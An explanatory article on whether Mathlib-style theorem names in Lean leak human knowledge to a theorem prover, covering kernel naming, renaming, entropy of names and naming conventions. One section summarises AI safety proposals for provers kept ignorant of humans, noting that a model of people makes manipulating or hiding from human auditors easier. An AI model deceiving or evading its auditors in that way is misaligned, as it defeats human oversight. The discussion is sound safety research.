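# Do systematic theorem names, such as Mathlib's, leak human knowledge or only restate the theorem?

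## What is a theorem name, and why would anyone worry that it leaks?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. The user enters definitions, states a theorem and supplies proof steps, and the program shows the effect of each step and verifies the proof (Blaauwbroek, 2024, *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge*). Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, which was called Coq until recently. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine the trustworthiness of a small logical core with the convenience of automated tools.

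Users of these programs build libraries so that a new proof can cite old theorems instead of starting from the axioms. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a library that covers fields including algebra, number theory, topology and probability. Contributors must follow a naming guide, under which most theorem names are based on the theorem's content. For example, `add_comm` is the theorem that addition is commutative.

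Whether such a name only repeats the theorem in short form matters little to a human reader, who already knows what commutativity is. It matters more to someone who wants to train a theorem prover, an AI system that finds proofs, on mathematics alone.

### One theorem, taken apart

Here is a definition and a theorem in Lean:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_add_comm (a b : Nat) : double (a + b) = double (b + a) :=
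  congrArg double (Nat.add_comm a b)
```

In Lean, the keyword `def` adds a new constant, which is a defined object that statements can refer to. Here the constant is `double`, a function that sends n to n + n. Addition and `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, are also constants.

The theorem follows the order given in Lean's reference manual. The theorem name, `double_add_comm`, comes first, and later proofs can use it to cite this result. The bound variables `a` and `b` come next. They stand for any two natural numbers and have no meaning outside this theorem. The statement, which is the formal sentence that the theorem proves, is between the colon and `:=`. The rest is the proof, which cites two theorems from Lean's core library: `Nat.add_comm`, which states that a + b equals b + a, and `congrArg`, which states that a function gives equal results on equal inputs.

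Now change the names.

```
def c1 (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem t1 (x y : Nat) : c1 (x + y) = c1 (y + x) :=
  congrArg c1 (Nat.add_comm x y)
```

Lean accepts this version as readily as the other because its kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof, never compares a theorem's name with its statement. A theorem called `fermats_last_theorem` whose statement is 1 + 1 = 2 would pass. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, says that the kernel uses names to address things and stores known results as a map from names to declarations. When given a new theorem, the kernel checks that no stored declaration already has that name, works out what the supplied proof proves, and compares this with the statement. Rocq likewise reports an error if the name already exists. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns more generally that a minimal checker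 does not protect against declarations that are logically sound but meant to fool a human reader.

A theorem needs a name only so that it can be cited. If the user writes `example` instead of `theorem`, Lean checks the proof without a name and then discards the result, according to *Module Contents*, a draft chapter of Lean's manual.

The names of bound variables matter even less, because the kernel does not rely on them. In Carneiro's (2024) formal account of the kernel, a constant keeps its name, while a bound variable is a number that counts outward to the place where the variable was introduced. After reading Carneiro's earlier work on Lean, O (2025) asked in *About alpha conversion in Lean 4* why Lean treats "the function taking x to x + 3" and "the function taking y to y + 3" as equal when the text contains no rule for renaming variables. The answer was that Lean needs no such rule,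 because the two functions become the same expression once numbers replace the variables.

Renaming means replacing names consistently throughout a library, so that every statement and proof stays valid. No two objects can end up with the same name, and every citation has to change along with the thing it cites. The kernel's special machinery for equality, quotient types, and number and text literals relies on constants with specific names. A translation table gets around this by letting the prover read and write the new names while the checker receives the old ones. Source files are harder to rename than kernel expressions because Lean can read part of a dotted identifier as a name and the rest as shorthand for an operation on the named object, and a plain search-and-replace may break the shorthand.

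Some real libraries already have names of the `t1` kind. Aspinall and Kaliszyk (2016), in *What's in a Theorem Name?*, contrast descriptive names from HOL Light, such as `ADD_ASSOC`, with labels such as `HOJODCM` and `LEBHIRJ` from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Mizar, an older system, uses the name of a theory and a number, as in `WAYBEL34:67`. Nobody could guess the statement from these opaque names. Aspinall and Kaliszyk borrow a distinction from philosophy and say such names have "denotation but not connotation", meaning that they pick out a theorem without describing it.

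### Why keep a prover ignorant?

The worry about names concerns what the prover learns while it works, not whether its proofs are correct. A checker can verify a proof regardless of the prover's knowledge or goals, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, likewise base their hopes for controlling very capable AI on mathematical proof.

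*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the general case for AI systems that do not model human beings. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design. If the system knows nothing about what people approve of, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design, but if it does know, the design may only look good. The paper frames this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information the system's outputs share with human judgement, the less independent a human audit is. The paper adds that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them or hide from them.

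*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar proposal under the heading "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and would use transparency tools to make sure that it does not reason about anything else. Such a model should be far less able to trick people. Hubinger acknowledges that a model confined to its sandbox might still build other models that are not, and that a system that never reasons about humans cannot help align AI with them.

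Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to take over much of the work of formal verification. They imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. It would have no significant knowledge of the world beyond mathematics and computer science, which they argue restricts its potential to seek power. But under the training plan they outline, it would read the published literature in those fields, which is written in natural language and full of authors, anecdotes and motives.

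Work on self-play, in which a system generates its own training problems, has a different purpose. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) treats mathematics as a game whose rules are a small set of axioms. It follows AlphaZero, which mastered board games without training on human games. The main appeal is learning without human examples, rather than safety. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) also use self-play, with one model that both invents conjectures and tries to prove them. They do this because correct formal proofs are scarce. They start from a language model, so their prover has already been trained on plenty of human text before self-play begins.

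So the idea of a prover that learns from formal mathematics alone, for the sake of safety, combines one group's safety argument with another group's method, the nearest thing to a purely formal one. The goal is still coherent, and theorem names are an obvious way that human knowledge could leak in.

A system trained on Mathlib is exposed to many human theorem names, while one that starts from axioms and invents its own theorems is exposed to none. Mathlib's files also contain comments in plain English, but a developer can delete those because Lean ignores them. Theorem names are harder to remove because later proofs cite theorems by name, so the developer has to replace them with something else.

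### Leakage and added information

Leakage here means human knowledge that reaches a prover through training data meant to be purely formal. Kumar and Garrabrant use the same word when they concede that a task with no obvious connection to people will still "leak" something about why people set it. They note, for example, that a set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed them. By that standard, the choice of theorems in a library leaks too, since people decided which theorems were worth proving. The narrower question is whether theorem names leak anything beyond what the statements already reveal.

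HOL Light has a theorem called `RIEMANN_MAPPING_THEOREM`, as Aspinall and Kaliszyk mention. Its statement is about open sets in the plane, and nobody could work out from it that a person called Riemann had anything to do with the theorem. By contrast, anyone who has the statement of `ADD_ASSOC` and knows the naming rules could have written down its name.

A name's added information is what a reader who already has the statement and the naming rules learns from the name. Information theory's standard measure of this is the conditional entropy H(name | statement, rules), which is how uncertain the reader still is about the name before seeing it. For one statement, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over the names that a person following the rules might give it, where p is the probability of each name. The figure for a library is the average over its statements.

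If the rules allow exactly one name, p is 1 and the entropy is zero. Aspinall and Kaliszyk found that HOL Light names usually shorten multiplication to `MUL` but occasionally to `MULT`, so a theorem on the associativity of multiplication might be called `MUL_ASSOC` or `MULT_ASSOC`. If the two are equally likely, the name adds one bit. If contributors choose `MUL` nine times in ten, the name adds about 0.47 bits on average, with very little from `MUL` and about 3.3 bits from `MULT`.

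That bit reflects a contributor's habits and carries no information about multiplication. Opaque names are a more extreme case. Seven capital letters drawn at random carry about 33 bits, far more than any choice between `MUL` and `MULT`, yet a prover could learn nothing about mathematics or people from them. Entropy measures how unpredictable a name is, not how much it means, but it does limit what the name can leak. If K is some piece of human knowledge, the name can reveal at most H(name | statement, rules) bits about K to a reader who has the statement and the rules. The name therefore leaks nothing to that reader when this entropy is zero, but when it is high, someone still has to check what the bits are about.

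The measure assumes a reader who knows the naming rules, but a newly built prover would have to learn them from examples. The rules are also a human product, since somebody decided that commutativity deserved a short word. But the rules add this information only once, even in a library of a hundred thousand theorems.

What a name conveys also depends on the prover's training. To a prover trained only on formal mathematics, `comm` is an arbitrary mark that tends to accompany statements of a certain shape. A model pretrained on large amounts of human text can connect it with what people have written about commutativity. Blaauwbroek makes this point about the symbol +, whose exact definition in a given formal library a language model cannot determine, but whose intended meaning it can infer fairly well from its pretraining. The name then only helps the model retrieve human knowledge it already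 contained. An experiment in which a pretrained model does better with names is therefore weak evidence that names would teach a formal-only prover anything.

### Three answers, and three kinds of renaming

On one view, systematic names only restate their theorems. The rules turn a statement into a name, so the names contain no human knowledge that renaming could remove. If this is right, a program given the statements and the rules should be able to reproduce nearly all the names.

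Another answer is that names carry human judgement. Naming rules leave some choices open, and people make those choices based on their views about which part of a statement matters and which results deserve a famous name. On this view, whatever the statement and the rules leave undetermined in a name partly reflects how people see mathematics, and a prover could learn from it.

Names may also serve as an index. A name computed from a theorem's statement adds no information, but it may save a prover a lot of work, because looking up `add_comm` is quicker than comparing the current goal with every statement in the library. Entropy does not measure that work. If names are mainly an index, renaming theorems for safety would slow down search without removing any knowledge. This answer is compatible with either of the others, and the truth may well be a mixture.

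Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish removing theorem names, such as `double_add_comm`, from removing the names of definitions, such as `double`. Blaauwbroek's own dataset, which represents Rocq's mathematics as a graph, drops the names of bound variables because he thinks they almost never carry meaning in practice. It keeps the names of definitions, which he thinks are more likely to be informative. The table applies the possible renamings to the example above, with `c1` for `double`, `c2` for `Nat` and `c3` for addition.

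| What changes | The theorem afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `double_add_comm (a b : Nat) : double (a + b) = double (b + a)` |
| Theorem names | `t1 (a b : Nat) : double (a + b) = double (b + a)` |
| Constants | `double_add_comm (a b : c2) : c1 (c3 a b) = c1 (c3 b a)` |
| Both | `t1 (a b : c2) : c1 (c3 a b) = c1 (c3 b a)` |

If only the theorem names are changed, any prover still has the words "double" and "Nat" in the statement. The danger is in the third row, where a developer renames the constants but leaves the theorem names alone. The word "double" is then gone from the statement but still in the theorem name, and a prover that is given `double_add_comm` next to a statement about `c1` and `c3` can start to match them up. The theorem name added nothing while the statement was readable, but now it adds a good deal. Whether a rule-made name is redundant therefore depends on whether the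 names inside the statement have been changed.

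## How is a Mathlib name built from its statement?

Contributors name a Mathlib theorem by going through its statement and writing down a word for each symbol, in an order set by the library. Mathlib's naming guide lists the words and explains the order. This system is meant to let a user who knows what a theorem states guess its name, or type the start of it and let the editor finish. Lean's standard library, a smaller collection that comes with the language, has its own guide, *Standard library naming conventions*, which follows much the same rules and also sets them out as an algorithm.

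### From symbols to words

Mathlib's dictionary covers about forty symbols. These are some of the common ones:

| Symbol | Word | Symbol | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | `add` | = | `eq` |
| * | `mul` | ≠ | `ne` |
| − (between two terms) | `sub` | ≤ | `le` |
| − (in front of one term) | `neg` | < | `lt` |
| 0 | `zero` | ∈ | `mem` |
| 1 | `one` | ↔ | `iff` |

The simplest names describe only the theorem's conclusion. For example, `succ_ne_zero` is the theorem that the successor of a natural number is not zero. Names leave out variables, so a full transcription of a * 0 = 0 would be `mul_zero_eq_zero`. But contributors often drop `eq` and everything after it when the beginning is enough, so the theorem is named `mul_zero`. Likewise, −(−a) = a is `neg_neg`. The words follow the order of the symbols, so 0 * a = 0 is `zero_mul`, and −a * −b becomes `neg_mul_neg` rather than `mul_neg_neg`.

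In a Mathlib name, hypotheses come after the conclusion, each preceded by `of`. For example, `lt_of_le_of_ne` is the theorem that if a ≤ b and a ≠ b, then a < b. The conclusion comes last in the statement but first in the name, while the hypotheses stay in the same order, so a theorem of the form A → B → C is named `C_of_A_of_B`. Contributors include hypotheses only when needed to distinguish theorems or clarify the meaning. For example, `mul_pos` is the theorem that the product of two positive numbers is positive, and its name omits the hypotheses that each number is positive.

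The `pos` in that name is an abbreviation. Mathlib prefers `pos`, `neg`, `nonpos` and `nonneg` to the literal `zero_lt`, `lt_zero`, `le_zero` and `zero_le`. So `neg` can mean either "less than zero" or a minus sign, and a reader has to tell which from the context.

Mathlib statements almost never contain ≥ or >, so contributors use `ge` and `gt` in names to refer to ≤ and < with the two sides swapped. For example, the theorem "if a < b, then b ≤ a is false" is named `not_le_of_gt`, although it contains no >. The name uses `gt` because a and b appear in the opposite order in a < b from their order in b ≤ a, the first relation in the name.

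### Words for whole patterns

Transcription fails for the usual example, a + b = b + a. Without the variables, the name would be `add_eq_add`, which fits any equation between two sums and omits the point of the theorem, that a and b have swapped places. Both guides therefore list fixed words that each stand for a pattern of variables. In the patterns below, which come from Lean's guide, f and g are functions or operations and R is a relation.

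| Word | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `comm` | f a b = f b a | `Nat.add_comm` |
| `assoc` | g (f a b) c = f a (g b c) | `Nat.add_sub_assoc` |
| `inj` | f a = f b ↔ a = b | `Int.neg_inj` |
| `cancel` | f a = f b → a = b, or g (f a) = a | `Nat.add_sub_cancel` |
| `mono` | a R b → f a R f b | `List.countP_mono_left` |

These patterns are broader than the ordinary meanings of the words. If f and g are both addition, `assoc` is the familiar associative law. But in `Nat.add_sub_assoc`, f is addition and g is subtraction, so the equation is (a + b) − c = a + (b − c), which few mathematicians would call associativity. `cancel` covers two different patterns. The first removes the same function from both sides of an equation. The second undoes one operation with another, as in `Nat.add_sub_cancel`, where (n + m) − m = n.

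A program could recognise most of these patterns, so a set word need not add anything that isn't in the statement. But the statement does not always determine the name. Lean has n + m = n + k ↔ m = k under two names, `Nat.add_left_cancel_iff` and `Nat.add_right_inj`, because two set words fit it. Mathlib's guide says that the conventions "are not perfect" and that (a + b) − b = a could be either `add_sub_self` or `add_sub_cancel`.

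The set words also took time to acquire fixed meanings. Morrison (2020), in *naming of injectivity lemmas*, found that Mathlib theorems ending in `_inj` came in three kinds. Some stated that f x = f y implies x = y, some stated that the two equations are equivalent, and some used the defined property `injective f`. The current guide assigns `_inj` to the equivalence and `_injective` to the defined property, but notes that many one-way theorems in Mathlib still have `inj` in their names.

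A defined property usually goes at the front of the name. The theorem that a closed interval is a closed set is named `isClosed_Icc`, where `Icc` is Mathlib's constant for such an interval. Properties that resemble a standard suffix go at the end instead, such as `_injective` and `_monotone`, which matches `_mono`.

### Dots and capitals

Many names begin with a namespace, a prefix that theorems about the same type share, such as the `Nat.` of `Nat.add_comm`. Under Lean's guide, contributors should choose the most specific namespace that appears in one of the theorem's hypotheses. For example, `List.Sublist.reverse` is the theorem that if one list is a sublist of another, written `l₁ <+ l₂`, then the same holds for the reversed lists. Its hypothesis is about sublists, so it belongs in the namespace `List.Sublist`. The version that states an equivalence has no hypothesis, so its name is `List.reverse_sublist`.

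This rule has more to do with saving keystrokes than with mathematics. If `h` is a proof that one list is a sublist of another, a user can write `h.reverse` to get the result for the reversed lists, and Lean works out the full name from the type of `h`. According to the guide, this convenience is occasionally a good reason to put copies of a theorem in several namespaces.

The choice between a dot and an underscore has changed over time. Lean's *library style*, a guide for Lean 2, uses `mul.comm` where Mathlib now uses `mul_comm`. For logical "and", `And.comm` still has a dot, while `and_assoc` has an underscore.

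Capitalization depends on what kind of thing a name refers to. Theorem names are in lower case with underscores. Types and propositions have a capital at the start of each word, as in `NeZero`, the property of not being zero. Functions and other data start in lower case and have capitals inside, as in `isPrefixOf`. When a constant's name appears in a theorem name, the contributor lowers its first letter and keeps the inner capitals, so the theorem about when `NeZero` holds is `neZero_iff`. Similarly, the constant `Nat.cast`, which converts a natural number into another kind of number, becomes `natCast` in `map_natCast`. Each piece between underscores therefore corresponds to one constant or connective, so a program can split a theorem name into meaningful units at its underscores. Names must also use American spelling, as in `factorization` rather than `factorisation`.

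### The statement as a tree

Lean's guide turns these habits into a procedure. It divides the work into a "mechanical part", which produces a long name, and a "creative part", which shortens it. Its worked example concerns hash maps, which store values under keys. Here `m` is a hash map, `a` is a key, and the statement is

```
m[a]? = some (m[a]'h')
```

This equation contains two ways to look up a key in a map. `m[a]?` works for any key and returns `some v` if the map has a value `v` under that key, or `none` otherwise. `m[a]'h'` returns the value itself but requires `h'`, a proof that the key is in the map. The theorem is that the two agree when the key is present.

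The contributor first chooses the namespace, `Std.HashMap`, and then reads the rest of the statement as a tree, with each function's arguments as its branches. The constants behind the two kinds of lookup are `getElem?` and `getElem`.

```
implies
├── hypothesis: ∈
│   ├── a
│   └── m
└── conclusion: =
    ├── getElem?
    │   ├── m
    │   └── a
    └── Option.some
        └── getElem
            ├── m
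            ├── a
            └── h'
```

The full statement also has five assumptions in square brackets, for example that Lean can compare and hash the keys. These are type-class arguments, which Lean fills in automatically, and the naming rules generally leave them out. The walk through the tree then goes as follows.

1. At an implication, name the conclusion first and then the hypotheses, with `_of_` between them.
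2. The conclusion is an equation. The equals sign stands between its two arguments, so its word does too: left side, `eq`, right side.
3. On the left is an ordinary function, which comes before its arguments. Its arguments are the variables `m` and `a`, and the rules skip variables. That leaves `getElem?`.
4. On the right is `Option.some`. The rules merge a namespace with the name that follows it, which gives `optionSome`. Its argument is `getElem`, whose own arguments are two variables and a proof, and the rules skip proofs as well. The right side is `optionSome_getElem`.
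5. The hypothesis a ∈ m consists of one symbol between two variables, so it gives `mem`.

Put together, the long name is `Std.HashMap.getElem?_eq_optionSome_getElem_of_mem`. Up to this point the contributor has made almost no choices.

Three heuristics then shorten the name. The contributor may drop the namespace of a function if it is clear from the context, which turns `optionSome` into `some`. After a symbol such as =, the right side can go, or the word for the symbol together with the right side. And a hypothesis can go if the reader would expect it anyway or if it already appears in the conclusion. The guide lists six names that could result. They differ in only two respects, how much of the right side they keep and whether they keep the hypothesis, so they fit in a small grid (each also has the prefix `Std.HashMap.`):

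| Kept from the right side | Hypothesis dropped | Hypothesis kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `getElem?_eq` | `getElem?_eq_of_mem` |
| `some` | `getElem?_eq_some` | `getElem?_eq_some_of_mem` |
| All of it | `getElem?_eq_some_getElem` | `getElem?_eq_some_getElem_of_mem` |

The list is not complete even by the guide's own heuristics, which would also allow `getElem?_of_mem`.

To choose among the six, the contributor has to look at the rest of the library. Lean has a third kind of lookup, `m[a]!`, which needs no proof, and another theorem relates `m[a]?` to `m[a]!`. Any name in the first two rows could also describe that theorem. Only the two names in the last row are specific enough, and the standard library uses the shorter one, `Std.HashMap.getElem?_eq_some_getElem`.

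So the name depends on more than the theorem's statement. If all six names were equally likely, a reader with only the statement and the rules would have about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the name. Knowing the neighbouring theorem reduces this to 1 bit, and a fixed preference for short names removes the rest. In a different library with the same theorem but no `m[a]!`, the name might well have been `getElem?_eq_some`.

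In another of the guide's examples, the theorem is that if a non-empty list is a prefix of another, both lists have the same first element. The algorithm produces `List.IsPrefix.head_eq_head_of_ne_nil`, which the standard library shortens to `List.IsPrefix.head`. Contributors sometimes keep a word that isn't needed to make the name unique. `List.head?_eq_none_iff` would be unique without its `iff`, but a user might take `List.head?_eq_none` for a one-way implication. Contributors are also supposed to give shorter names to theorems that they want people to use more. For example, the library has two versions of the theorem that looking up a missing key returns `none`. The version with ∈ is named `getElem?_eq_none`, and the version with the function `contains` is named `getElem?_eq_none_of_contains_eq_false`, because ∈ is the preferred notation.

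According to Lean's guide, there are "very few hard rules, many heuristics" and no deterministic algorithm for choosing good names, and contributors may ignore a suggestion that leads to nonsense.

### Is the mechanical part really mechanical?

One of the rules for walking the tree is still in dispute. A structure in Lean is an object with named fields, and a structure projection is a function that reads one of them. Users normally write the projection after the object, with a dot, as in `F.obj X`. The standard library's guide accordingly puts a projection's name last, whereas an ordinary function's name comes first. Mehta (2025) pointed out in a Lean community forum thread, *Naming convention for structure projections and dot notation*, that Mathlib was inconsistent. It has `Functor.comp_obj`, with the projection `obj` at the end, but elsewhere dot notation doesn't affect the name. Markus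 Himmel replied that the standard library had adopted the rule in the belief that this was the preferred order in Mathlib. That belief came from `simps`, a tool that generates simple theorems about structures and puts projections last in their names. Batteries, another Lean library, had chosen the opposite order. Several participants preferred a rule with no special case for projections, though it would mean renaming much of Mathlib's category theory. Participants were still drafting proposals in November 2025.

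Apart from such disputes, a computer can carry out the mechanical part. Lean already stores a recommended spelling for notations in a form that programs can read, which amounts to a built-in symbol dictionary. Arnez (2025), in *automatic spelling generation & comparison*, wrote a program that generates the long name of a theorem and compares it with the name that people chose. The results for 15,367 Lean theorems were:

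| How the human name compares with the generated one | Theorems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 898 | 5.8% |
| Same words in the same order, with some left out | 9,489 | 61.7% |
| The same, once the program ignores set words | 3,072 | 20.0% |
| Same words in a different order, ignoring set words | 446 | 2.9% |
| No match | 1,462 | 9.5% |

People hardly ever use the full generated name, but most of the names they do use could be made by deleting words from it. The longest generated names are too unwieldy for anyone to keep. For example, Lean's developers called one theorem `toListModel_updateCell`, but the program's suggested name has 27 parts separated by underscores, not counting the namespace.

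The test is lenient. A two-word name fits inside many 27-word names, so a match shows that a name is consistent with the rules, not that the rules would have produced it. The program also ignores a fixed set of words. Arnez acknowledges that `eq_trans` passes because the program drops `trans` and compares only `eq`. The words it had to ignore most often were `self` (in 693 theorems), `left` (483), `right` (471) and `congr` (230). `comm` occurred in 112.

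Some of the mismatches came from gaps in the program, but others were human mistakes. Several theorems about arrays had `nil`, the word for an empty list, in their names instead of `empty`, the word for an empty array. The words in `List.filter_length_eq_length` were in the wrong order. Lean's developers had prepared corrections for both kinds of error within four days. The naming rules are therefore definite enough for a program to find wrong names, even if they don't determine the right one.

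### Names that software writes

Software has generated some of Mathlib's names for years. Mathematicians write a group's operation as either multiplication or addition, and nearly every theorem in one notation has a counterpart in the other. Contributors prove the multiplicative version and tag it with `@[to_additive]`, and Lean then generates the additive statement, proof and name. In the example from Mathlib's documentation, tagging `mul_comm'`, which states that x * y = y * x, creates `add_comm'`, which states that x + y = y + x.

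The new name comes from the old name. For the namespace, the software takes the longest prefix for which it already knows an additive counterpart, so that `QuotientGroup` becomes `QuotientAddGroup`. It translates the part after the last dot with a word table, as Mathlib's page on the name generator explains. The page uses an invented name that is as awkward as possible:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
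| Original name | `InvHMulLEConjugate₂SMul_ne_top` |
| Split at underscores and at capitals | `Inv`, `HMul`, `LE`, `Conjugate₂`, `SMul`, `_`, `ne`, `_`, `top` |
| Look up each piece in the table | `Neg`, `HAdd`, `LE`, `Conjugate₂`, `VAdd`, `_`, `ne`, `_`, `top` |

Inverses become negatives and the various multiplications become additions, while parts of a name not in the table stay unchanged. A second table then replaces translations that are correct word by word but that nobody uses. The multiplicative counterpart of "0 ≤ a" is "1 ≤ a", so `OneLE` becomes `ZeroLE`, which the second table changes to `Nonneg`. Similarly, `MulSupport` becomes `AddSupport` and then `Support`.

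`to_additive` derives each new name from an existing human-written name, not from the theorem's statement, so it carries over the choices a person made. For example, someone chose the word `comm` in `mul_comm'`, and the table leaves that word unchanged. The name `add_comm'` therefore adds no information for a reader who has `mul_comm'` and the two tables. But `to_additive` is no evidence that software could have named the first theorem.

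People also have to maintain the tables. Cuijpers (2024), in *adding items to fixAbbreviation in to_additive*, proposed new abbreviation entries for "idempotent" and "integral" while adding quantales (ordered structures built on semigroups) to Mathlib, because the existing entries did not cover them. Gouëzel (2025), in *weird `toAdditive` name*, found that the software had correctly turned `ContinuousMul.measurableMul` into `ContinuousAdd.measurableAdd` but had turned `ContinuousMul.measurableMul₂` into `ContinuousAdd.measurableMul₂`. The splitter treated `Mul₂` as a single word, and the table had no entry for it. One suggestion was to add an entry for every subscript, but Floris van Doorn preferred to have the splitter separate words at subscripts, as it already did at underscores.

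Contributors sometimes have to supply the additive name by hand, as in `@[to_additive add_foo]`, usually because only part of a statement should change. For example, multiplication of natural numbers has to remain multiplication in the additive version. The software has heuristics for leaving such parts of the statement unchanged, and contributors can mark further types as exempt. However, the name generator doesn't use those marks and would change every `mul` in the name.

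### Reversing an order

A newer tag, `@[to_dual]`, uses the same machinery for a different symmetry. Reversing an order, so that a ≤ b becomes b ≤ a, turns every theorem about maxima into one about minima. Mathlib's *The @[to_dual] attribute* gives the example of `max_comm'`, from which the software generates `min_comm'`. In its next example, `min_le_left`, the dual has to be named by hand. The theorem states that min a b ≤ a, and its dual, a ≤ max a b, should be called `le_max_left`. A word table that exchanges `min` and `max` would give `max_le_left`, because it replaces words without moving them, even though the two sides of ≤ have changed places.

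Theorems that contain only ≤ and < caused a more basic difficulty. Hernández (2024), in *Order dual tactic*, asked whether anyone was working on such a tool, and Bryan Gin-ge Chen built a prototype in early 2025 on top of the `to_additive` code. Take the theorem `le_of_lt_or_eq`: if a < b or a = b, then a ≤ b. Its dual says that if b < a or a = b, then b ≤ a. The two statements differ only in their variables, which names leave out, so the naming rules give both theorems the same name. Chen temporarily resolved the clash by adding `OD`, for "order dual", to the end of the dual's name. Violeta Hernández remarked that many of Mathlib's `ge` and `gt` names originally came from clashes of this kind.

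The software must also reverse only the intended order. In *to_dual tagging*, Gouëzel (2026) tried to derive the definition of a function's right-hand limit from that of its left-hand limit. He supplied the new name, `Function.rightLim`, himself, but Lean rejected the translated definition. Mathlib defines limits through objects called filters, which have their own order, and the tool had reversed that order along with the order of the number line. Exempting filters fixed the definition, but the next theorems failed because they depended on other definitions that nobody had tagged yet, so contributors have to start with the most basic definitions and work upwards.

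### The same theorems in other libraries

Other libraries also have naming rules, but their names look quite different. Mathematical Components, or MathComp, is a large library for Rocq whose names are shorter than Mathlib's because single letters at the end replace the set words. `C` stands for commutativity, `A` for associativity, `K` for cancellation and `I` for injectivity. A letter also marks the type, where Mathlib would use a namespace. `addnC` is the commutativity of addition for natural numbers, and `addrC` is the same law in a ring. HOL Light's names consist of whole words or abbreviations in capitals.

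| Theorem about natural numbers | Lean | MathComp | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition is commutative | `Nat.add_comm` | `addnC` | `ADD_SYM` |
| Addition is associative | `Nat.add_assoc` | `addnA` | `ADD_ASSOC` |
| If m < n, then m ≤ n | `Nat.le_of_lt` | `ltnW` | `LT_IMP_LE` |

In the last row, HOL Light's users put the hypothesis first and Lean's users put the conclusion first. The `W` in the MathComp name stands for "weakening", since m ≤ n is a weaker claim than m < n, and no part of the name stands for ≤. In the first row, HOL Light's `SYM` corresponds to Lean's `comm`. Lean uses `symm` for relations, as in the theorem that a = b implies b = a.

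## What does a name say that its statement does not?

A library's choice between `comm`, `SYM` and `C` adds information only once, because a reader soon learns which label the library uses. The more important choices are the ones a reader still can't predict after learning the library's conventions. A few of them depend on a judgement about mathematics, such as which theorems are worth remembering, and these might help a prover. Many depend on something else, such as the year somebody added the theorem.

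### English words

Most words in a Mathlib name repeat the names of constants in the statement. For example, the constants behind + and ≤ are `HAdd.hAdd` and `LE.le`, so the name `add_le_add` adds no information as long as those constants keep their names.

Fixed words such as `comm` don't repeat a constant from the statement, but they add little for a reader who has the list of patterns they stand for. The list itself contains a little mathematical knowledge, because countless patterns of variables are possible and the seventeen special words in Lean's guide mostly stand for ones that recur in mathematics. A prover could recover much of this knowledge by counting which patterns are most common in the statements.

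Some theorems appear under two names, one using an established term and the other transcribing the statement, with the same mathematical content. Lean has both `Nat.lt_asymm` and `Nat.not_lt_of_gt` for the theorem that if m < n, then n < m is false. In Gerbscheid's (2025) Lean forum thread, *duplicate declarations*, Robin Arnez explained that users who don't know the term "asymmetric" can still find the theorem under the other name. Browning (2022), in *Duplicate lemma*, asked why Mathlib had a * a⁻¹ = 1 as both `mul_right_inv` and `mul_inv_self`. Mario Carneiro answered that people sometimes have more than one guess at a name.

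### Short names for useful theorems

Lean's rule is to give shorter names to the theorems that people should use most, so the length of a name contains advice that the theorem's statement lacks.

The advice can conflict with the other rules. Li (2025), in *Naming convention for iff and one direction of iff*, wanted to name two theorems about equivalent sequences. One was that if the first sequence is Cauchy (its terms get arbitrarily close together), then so is the second. The other was that the first is Cauchy if and only if the second is. Li's best attempt to follow the conventions gave `cauchy_of_equiv` and `cauchy_iff_cauchy_of_equiv`, so the theorem Li expected to use more often got the longer name.

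A short name does not always mean that a theorem is important. In Dorais's (2023) *How to name this lemma?*, Kyle Miller suggested `swap_eq_iff` for the theorem swap x = y ↔ x = swap y, where `swap` reverses the result of a comparison. He described it as a shortening of `swap_eq_iff_eq_swap`. Mathlib's theorem of the same form about inverses keeps the full name, `inv_eq_iff_eq_inv`, and there is no obvious mathematical reason for the difference.

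A renaming in March 2024 led to an open argument about what a short name should mean. Van Doorn (2024), in *renaming basic Group(WithZero) lemmas*, asked for comments on a proposal by Yaël Dillies to rename the laws by which multiplication and division cancel. Two theorems could claim the bare name `mul_div_cancel`:

- (a * b) / b = a, which holds in every group
- a * (b / a) = b, which needs multiplication to be commutative

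Eric Wieser suggested giving the simpler name to the theorem that doesn't need commutativity. Under that rule, readers could have inferred from a short name that the theorem was the more general one. Floris van Doorn replied that he didn't think Mathlib used the rule. For example, `mul_inv` is the law (a * b)⁻¹ = a⁻¹ * b⁻¹, which needs commutativity, while the law for all groups, (a * b)⁻¹ = b⁻¹ * a⁻¹, has the longer name `mul_inv_rev`. Dillies preferred a scheme in which `mul_div_cancel` and `div_mul_cancel` were mirror images, and the less general theorem got the short name.

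So a short name may mean that a theorem is useful, that its developers recommend it, or that it completes a tidy table. The hint about usefulness is still the best candidate for mathematical knowledge in a rule-made name. A prover facing a very large library would benefit from knowing which few thousand theorems are used most, but it can learn this by counting how often later proofs cite each theorem, and consistent renaming doesn't change those counts. The name adds information only when a theorem is too new to have been cited.

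### Names made for typing

Mathlib has the theorem "if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a = b" under two names, `le_antisymm` and `LE.le.antisymm`. In Gerbscheid's thread, Bhavik Mehta called this an "expected" duplicate, because the second version suits dot notation and the first is easier when dot notation isn't available. Mathlib's guide also gives `LT.lt.not_ge` as a second name for `not_le_of_gt`.

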